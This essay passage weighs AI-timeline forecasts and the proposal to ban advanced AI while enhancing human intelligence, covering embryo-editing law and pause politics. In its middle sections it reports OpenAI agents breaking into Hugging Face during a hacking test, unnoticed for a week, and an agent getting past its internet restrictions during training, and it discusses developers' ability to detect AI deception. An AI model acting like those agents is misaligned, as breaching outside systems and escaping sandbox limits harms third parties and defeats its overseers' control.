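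Several forecasters brought their dates forward in November 2026, after METR published a study of Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the study estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. The uncertainty range was 1.5 to 2.8 times. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as disclosed in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

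The estimate surprised experienced forecasters. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also by Mowshowitz, says that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The AI Futures Project concluded that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive forecast from their August model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

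They now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. They support the date with several calculations, most of which give results between early 2027 and mid-2028. Many of these calculations rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

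The same group's dates have moved far in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the dates little in August, and the large move to 2027 came less than three months later. The group deserves credit for publishing each revision, but dates that move by years within months are a weak basis for planning.

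The table gives some current forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and related milestones. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report | October 2026 | AGI, with no definition | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
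| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | Late 2026 | AGI | 65% by 2028, up from 50% |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First "general AI" | October 2032 |
| LEAP panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, with a demanding definition | 2050 |

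Much of the gap between the 2027 and 2050 forecasts comes from different definitions of AGI. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the LEAP panel requires AI to outperform the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a person. An AI that could do all AI research might still miss this standard in law or accountancy. The panel also answered before the autumn's results in mathematics and METR's report. Its 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the typical panellist thought 80% likely.

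Differing definitions don't explain all of the disagreement between forecasts. Anyone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and a rapid take-off after it should also expect AGI, as the panel defines it, within a few years. Mowshowitz takes a middle position in *Quickly, There's No Time*, where he calls superintelligence in 2027 a serious possibility but objects to people who treat it as the expected outcome.

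The writer Ramez Naam thinks the early dates rest on the wrong data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares forecasts with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, where real work is messier than test problems. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implies. But he had little data from Anthropic, which is where METR's evidence of acceleration comes from.

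### Testing a take-off forecast

A forecaster can be right about every test score and still be wrong about take-off, because test scores concern how capable AI will be on a certain date, while take-off concerns how AI will affect the speed of further research. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades. They can agree about next year's scores while disagreeing about what those scores mean for real work.

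Nobody has yet found a way to identify accurate long-term forecasters from their short-term results. Among the 421 respondents to Epoch AI's survey, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, including those from AI.

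A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to a take-off by 2030, and then AI gets a high score on a difficult test. If that score was 80% likely given a coming take-off and 60% likely given steady progress, her estimate should rise only from 50% to 57%. A lasting doubling in the speed of progress would be much stronger evidence. If it was 50% likely before a take-off and 10% likely otherwise, her estimate should rise from 50% to 83%.

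METR's finding is therefore more relevant than any test score, though it covers only one company and about a year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence could follow within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. A one-time speedup could fade once AI has made the easier improvements.

Some take-off claims are also conditional. Armstrong and Sotala's types of prediction include conditional ones, such as the economist Robin Hanson's 1994 claim that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were cheap and easy to copy. Nobody can test that claim until such an AI exists. Likewise, nobody can test the claim that automated AI research would lead quickly to superintelligence until AI can do nearly all of the research.

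All the older forecasts of superhuman machines whose dates have passed, such as Good's and Yudkowsky's, were wrong. None of the detailed modern forecasts of a take-off has reached its date. The first major one to do so will be *AI 2027*, in early 2028, but people could still dispute what a miss shows. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The team as a whole never felt sure of the outcome by that date.

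### Vague wording

A forecaster who leaves the outcome vague can usually claim to have been right. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, has been unusually open about its record, grading 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. But the latest edition's list for the coming year ends with "AGI 2027", which Lee points out nobody can grade fairly because the report does not define AGI.

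Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is also imprecise. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction, but had to work out a precise version before giving reasons to doubt it. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has since implied a slightly later date.

IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* makes the same complaint about Kurzweil, and the reviews of his predictions show how much his score depends on how his statements are divided into predictions. He wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Volunteers marked these as two predictions, one false and one true, although the true one required no foresight. A forecaster who adds enough safe statements to a risky one can score 50% or more without getting anything important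 right.

Some of de Grey's and Collins's forecasts have the same fault. But a death rate or an approved drug is easier to define than general intelligence, which gives biologists one advantage.

### Dates within the forecaster's lifetime

In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT collected her colleagues' predictions of when people would copy their minds into computers. She noticed that the dates tended to fall around the forecaster's seventieth birthday. The writer Kevin Kelly later named this pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to the law, people tend to predict that developments they hope for will arrive just in time for them to benefit.

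| Forecaster | Born | Forecast | Age that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1916 | Ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | 84 |
| Dyson | 1923 | Biotechnology dominates the years to 2057 | 134 |
| Vinge | 1944 | Superhuman intelligence by 2030 | 86 |
| Kurzweil | 1948 | Human-level AI by 2029 | 81 |
| Kurzweil | 1948 | Longevity escape velocity by 2032 | 84 |
| De Grey | 1963 | Even odds of escape velocity by 2036 | 73 |
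| Yudkowsky | 1979 | Singularity by 2021 | 42 |

Several of these dates fit the pattern well, but a list of famous futurists is a poor sample. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala tested the claim on 95 dated predictions of AI. The dates were spread widely on both sides of the end of each forecaster's expected life, rather than clustered near it as the claim implies. More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever the forecaster's age. A date that close makes a forecast seem important, but few people will remember the forecast by the time it comes due.

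The study did not cover longevity forecasts, where the temptation to predict a date within one's own lifetime should be stronger. A researcher who predicts longevity escape velocity twenty years too early may die before it arrives, whereas the same error about AI may only be embarrassing. Vinge died in 2024, six years before the end of his forecast period. Still, a convenient date is not evidence that a forecast is wrong, and young forecasters can hardly avoid one. A 35-year-old who expects a result in 2028 would have the same personal interest in almost any date before 2070.

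## Whether society could choose the biological route instead of AI

If AI that outperforms human researchers is only a few years away, no biological programme can produce superhuman intelligence first unless governments hold AI back. Some of the people who most fear superintelligence propose stopping the most advanced AI work, spending decades raising human intelligence, and then leaving more capable people to build AI safely.

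The plan assumes that governments can restrain AI for decades, that enhancement works, and that enhanced people would use their abilities well. Genetics is too immature to settle whether enhancement works, but there is already plenty of evidence about whether governments can restrain AI and plenty of argument about how enhanced people would use their abilities.

### Enhancing people before building AI

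Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, make the best-known case. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Nobody has solved the alignment problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. On the book's website, *Resources for Chapter 13* calls for a global ban on advanced AI development "for a long period of time".

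In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the same site, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the problem looks solvable, but not by researchers of today's ability. They worry that people cannot tell a real solution from one that only seems right, just as alchemists sincerely thought they could turn lead into gold. Experiments eventually expose such mistakes in most fields, but they think the first serious mistake with a superintelligence would leave no chance to try again. People "one or two steps beyond" Einstein or von Neumann might notice their own wishful thinking and expect a solution to work only when it really would.

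Many AI researchers hope that AI will solve the alignment problem for them. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI intelligent enough to do so would already be dangerous, and that people could not check its answer. Humans, by contrast, come "pre-aligned". In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they add that people have some chance of telling who is kind. More capable people might also design better treaties and policies, even if they could not solve alignment either.

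Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect enhanced people to compete with AI, an idea that *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* calls "doomed". Enhanced researchers would need years or decades to work on alignment, so the AI companies would have to shut down first. But a ban could not last for ever. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* expects researchers to find ever more efficient ways of building AI, or a rogue developer to evade the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want enhancement to take place while a ban holds. They present it as one option among several, and are very uncertain whether it would work.

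Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a more definite target of many people seven standard deviations above average in intelligence, because he thinks safe AI requires solving philosophical problems too hard for anyone alive. That level corresponds to an IQ of 205, which the bell curve predicts for about one person in 780 billion.

### Whether abler people would reduce the danger

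*HIA and X-risk part 1* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025, published as tsvibt) addresses the objection that more intelligent people might build dangerous AI sooner. One of its arguments is a reversal test, a form of reasoning Bostrom helped develop. Benson-Tilsen says that making everyone less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI, and that today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best possible one by chance, so raising it would probably help.

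He admits this is not a proof, and its starting point is open to doubt. A less intelligent population would probably build superintelligence later, if at all, so lower intelligence might well reduce the risk.

His better argument is that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones, just as operating on a patient takes more knowledge than cutting one with a knife. Someone who doesn't care about safety can also build one AI after another and learn from each failure, whereas a safe superintelligence may have to work the first time. Extra ability should therefore help careful people more than reckless ones. But MIRI argues that work on AI capability is easier to divide among many people than work on safety. Many moderately enhanced people could therefore speed up capability work, while only a few exceptional ones could help with safety.

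Benson-Tilsen also expects very able people to recognise the danger and refuse to build such systems. If enough of them warned of it, ordinary AI researchers would find it harder to dismiss the warnings as ignorance. Recent history is discouraging, however. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Although they understood the danger, all three also had competitors, and they have continued to build more powerful systems.

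He also argues that a population with millions of geniuses would have less reason to gamble on AI, because the geniuses could cure diseases and create wealth themselves. That could help keep a ban in place later, but not in the first decades, when they are still children.

### Whether enhanced people could be trusted

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks enhancement would make the alignment problem worse. A society that relied on highly enhanced people for its science and economy would soon depend on their decisions. It is well established that humans can be selfish, that some are skilled deceivers, and that power tends to corrupt them, while people only fear that an AI might have these flaws.

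Developers also have far more control over an AI than anyone has over a person. They can choose its training data, read much of its written reasoning, and look for signs of deception in its internal activity. They can stop it, restore an earlier version, or try a different kind of training on each of several copies. Once they have one trustworthy system, they can run it everywhere. None of this works with people. Each enhanced person would develop differently, so a society would have to succeed with each one separately, and each experiment in producing better character would take about 20 years.

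Millidge asks what a society would do if a tenth of a generation turned out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take power. A company can switch off a faulty AI, but a government cannot decently execute people or imprison them for life for what they might do. He adds that neuroscience advanced enough to read and correct their thoughts would probably also let someone build AI by copying the brain, which would undermine the ban on AI.

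This comparison credits AI developers with more control than they have shown. The power to pause a system is of little use to developers who do not know what it is doing. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

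*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a reply to Millidge by a forum writer called kh, argues that if a being's values depend fairly smoothly on how it is built and raised, then slightly altered people who grow up in slightly altered societies should have roughly the values that people have now. AIs are built and raised differently from people. Enhanced children would also grow up in many families, schools and countries, so no single company would control them. They would need the same air, food and laws as everyone else, so it would be hard for them to make the world unliveable for others without harming themselves. Change would come slowly enough for governments to respond to each step.

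Another contributor to the discussion thinks a society could cope if 1% of enhanced people were psychopaths, because the other 99% would be just as able and would have strong reason to stop them. A dangerous AI, unlike a psychopath, could copy itself thousands of times.

These are good reasons to expect modestly enhanced people to be safe, but they weaken as the enhancement gets stronger, and the plan needs strong enhancement. Nobody has met a person with an IQ of 205, so experience with ordinary people is little help in predicting how such a person would think or what they would want. Yudkowsky and Soares try to limit the danger by raising intelligence slowly, choosing people who are visibly altruistic and placing them in well-designed institutions. They accept that fear of a power grab would be reasonable. But each extra generation spent on caution means the ban on AI has to last decades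 longer.

Millidge also denies that humans have special access to good values. He thinks that people learn their morals mostly from culture and language, and that language models can learn them from the same sources. But a model can know what people consider right without acting on it, and the models' knowledge of morality did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

### Human nature as the danger

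Pearce rejects the assumption that humans' present values are good enough. He calls preserving human nature in its present form the greatest underlying threat to the future of conscious life, greater than a runaway AI. Men killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century, and governments spend over a trillion dollars a year on weapons. On this view, making humans more intelligent without changing their character would increase their capacity to do harm.

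He considers several biological ways of making people kinder. A safe, long-lasting version of MDMA (ecstasy) might work, but he doubts that people would accept being drugged from childhood. More oxytocin, a hormone involved in trust, can strengthen loyalty to one's own group and so increase hostility to outsiders. He is most hopeful about something like mirror-touch synaesthesia, a rare condition in which people who see someone hurt feel the pain themselves.

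Pearce admits that timescale is the biggest problem with all these ideas, and that wars may kill vast numbers of people before any of them is ready. Selecting for character would also be harder than selecting for intelligence, because psychologists find character harder to measure. And it could be abused, since a parent or a dictator might prefer obedience to kindness.

A reader commenting on Benson-Tilsen's post *New cause area* proposes giving free cognitive enhancement only to people who also accept moral enhancement, but concedes that someone would have to decide what counts as moral improvement. The same reader sees one clear advantage in the biological route, which is that enhanced humans would certainly be conscious, whereas a world run by unconscious machines might contain nobody to enjoy it.

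Other critics regard the whole idea as eugenics, as in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. A reader of *New cause area* points out that advocates will not control how societies use the technology, and that groups who consider others genetically inferior have a long record of atrocities. Benson-Tilsen replies that parents should make the choices without pressure from the state, and that differences in uptake and luck would produce a continuum of ability rather than a separate caste. He wants the technology to be cheap, and guesses strong enhancement could eventually cost $5,000 to $25,000 per embryo.

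His reply protects parents but somewhat weakens the plan. If no government may pressure parents, society can permit the biological route but cannot guarantee that anyone will take it. Many parents might choose only to avoid disease. Their children would also have no duty to work on AI safety.

### Pauses of weeks against a need for decades

In 2026, AI companies showed for the first time that they would interrupt important training for safety. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier kinds of training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

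A wider pause followed in September, when an OpenAI agent got past its internet restrictions during training. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that the company had stopped other training and testing of its most capable models with tools. OpenAI set no end date, but said it would resume once confident in its safeguards. All these pauses were meant to fix particular faults so that work could continue. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after its largest run restarted.

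Calls for a longer slowdown also grew. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed that AI needed pacing, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). But Amodei has asked only for "an extra year or two". The letter "Pacing the Frontier" also concerns the speed of AI development, as its title suggests, not a halt for a generation.

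The biological route needs about 40 to 50 years.

| Pause or request | Length | Share of 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's partial training pause, August 2026 | Two weeks | 0.1% |
| Anthropic's pause in riskier training, 2026 | Several weeks | Well under 1% |
| Open letter of March 2023, which no leading company followed | Six months | About 1% |
| Amodei's request | One or two years | 2.5–5% |

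Even the modest requests met resistance from the American government. President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). He then signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force. The American and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI and to share news of incidents. A treaty would need such contacts, but neither government has offered to stop developing AI.

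Competition also makes a unilateral halt unlikely. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its rivals, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

A serious disaster could quickly create political support for a ban, but the ban would then have to survive for decades. For an even chance of lasting 40 years, its risk of failing could not exceed about 1.7% a year. The ban would also become harder to enforce. Governments can find the huge data centres that advanced AI now needs, but if secret or permitted research made algorithms just 20% more efficient each year, far less than the recent threefold annual gains, the computing needed for a given system would fall about 1,500-fold in 40 years.

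Benson-Tilsen concedes in *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026) that choosing children's genes would be almost useless if AGI came within 15 years. He doubts that anyone can be confident it will come that soon, because he thinks current systems mostly reproduce skills learned from human examples and have little ability to form new ideas. Mother Jones (2026) describes him as optimistic about how much time remains. The mathematical results of autumn 2026, if they hold up, make his view of current systems harder to defend.

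He also argues that starting early is worthwhile even if AGI will probably come first. In his calculation, AGI has a fixed chance of arriving each year, and it kills everyone unless enhanced people have already made the world safe. The next table repeats the calculation for yearly chances of 5% and 10%, and adds a lower chance that might apply under a fairly effective ban.

| Chance of AGI each year | Chance of no AGI within 40 years | Risk avoided by being ready in 40 years instead of 50 |
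|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 8 percentage points |
| 5% | 13% | 5 percentage points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 1 percentage point |

One percentage point of extinction risk is a great deal, so the calculation supports spending some money on the research, but it doesn't justify relying on the plan. If the yearly risk is 5%, there is an 87% chance that AGI arrives before the enhanced people are ready, and the figures assume that these people are certain to succeed if they are ready in time. Keeping the yearly risk as low as in the top row would itself require a political achievement with little precedent.

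### Laws against editing embryos

Governments have done little to slow AI, but many already forbid part of the biological route. Françoise Baylis and colleagues reviewed the rules in 2020 and found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Five of the 75 allowed possible exceptions, and no country expressly permitted the practice. Since 2015, the US Congress has used a clause in the annual budget to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of it.

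The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke these rules. In 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Doctors already had safer ways to keep the father from passing HIV to his children. The edits did not reproduce the natural variant he was trying to copy, and some of the girls' cells may not have been edited. A third edited child was born later. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

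In May 2025, three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Their members mostly support genetic medicine, but the organisations asked for a longer halt than Amodei has requested for AI. If governments agreed and extended the moratorium once, the first children edited afterwards would reach adulthood in the second half of the 2060s at the earliest.

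The two start-ups that want to edit embryos for health may look for countries with more permissive laws. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates, and that its investors included Sam Altman. Some of the money behind the biological route therefore comes from people who are also building AI and evidently see no need to choose between the two.

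Mitochondrial donation in Britain suggests how a careful exception could work. The method replaces a mother's faulty mitochondria with a donor's, a change that her daughters can pass on. Parliament legalised it in 2015, but only to help families avoid severe disease. Doctors did not report the first British births until 2025, when they announced eight babies, including one set of twins, born to seven families.

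Embryo selection faces fewer legal obstacles, especially in the United States, where companies can sell intelligence scores for embryos. British clinics may not choose embryos by such scores, but some patients have obtained their embryos' genetic data and sent it to an American company. But selection alone adds only a few IQ points.

The public also supports gene editing more for treating disease than for raising intelligence. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 72% of Americans thought it appropriate to edit a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth, but only 19% thought it appropriate to make the baby more intelligent. Benson-Tilsen guesses that about 30% of people support using such technology to raise intelligence.

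People may accept embryo selection more readily than gene editing. In a survey published in 2023, Michelle Meyer and colleagues asked more than 6,000 Americans to imagine that they were already using IVF and could improve their child's chance of attending a top university at no extra cost. For this purpose, 38% were more likely than not to use embryo screening, and 28% to use gene editing. That would be enough customers for a large industry, but much less support than a government would need to make human enhancement its main answer to AI.

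### The risk of a biological catastrophe

A world that replaced AI with biotechnology would still have dangerous technology. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror life. Many of the molecules that make up living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, but life consistently uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

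The scientists thought that nobody could build a mirror organism for at least ten years. They recommended that researchers not try, and that funders not pay for it, unless strong new evidence showed it to be safe. Some of them had previously worked towards mirror life. It was a good moment to stop because, unlike with advanced AI, no company yet had a product to defend and most of the expected benefits were available by safer means.

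Embryo selection does not require engineered microbes, so a government could support it and still ban mirror life. The broader biological programme is harder to separate from its dangers, because cheap DNA and automated laboratories help people make weapons as well as medicines.

Raising intelligence could add to that risk. Pearce quotes Yudkowsky's warning that the IQ a person needs to destroy the world falls by a point every year and a half. This is a slogan, not a measurement, but taken literally it means that making everyone 15 points more intelligent would put as many people above the threshold as 22 years of technological progress. It would also produce more people able to detect an outbreak and develop a vaccine, though they would have to act after the attacker had begun.
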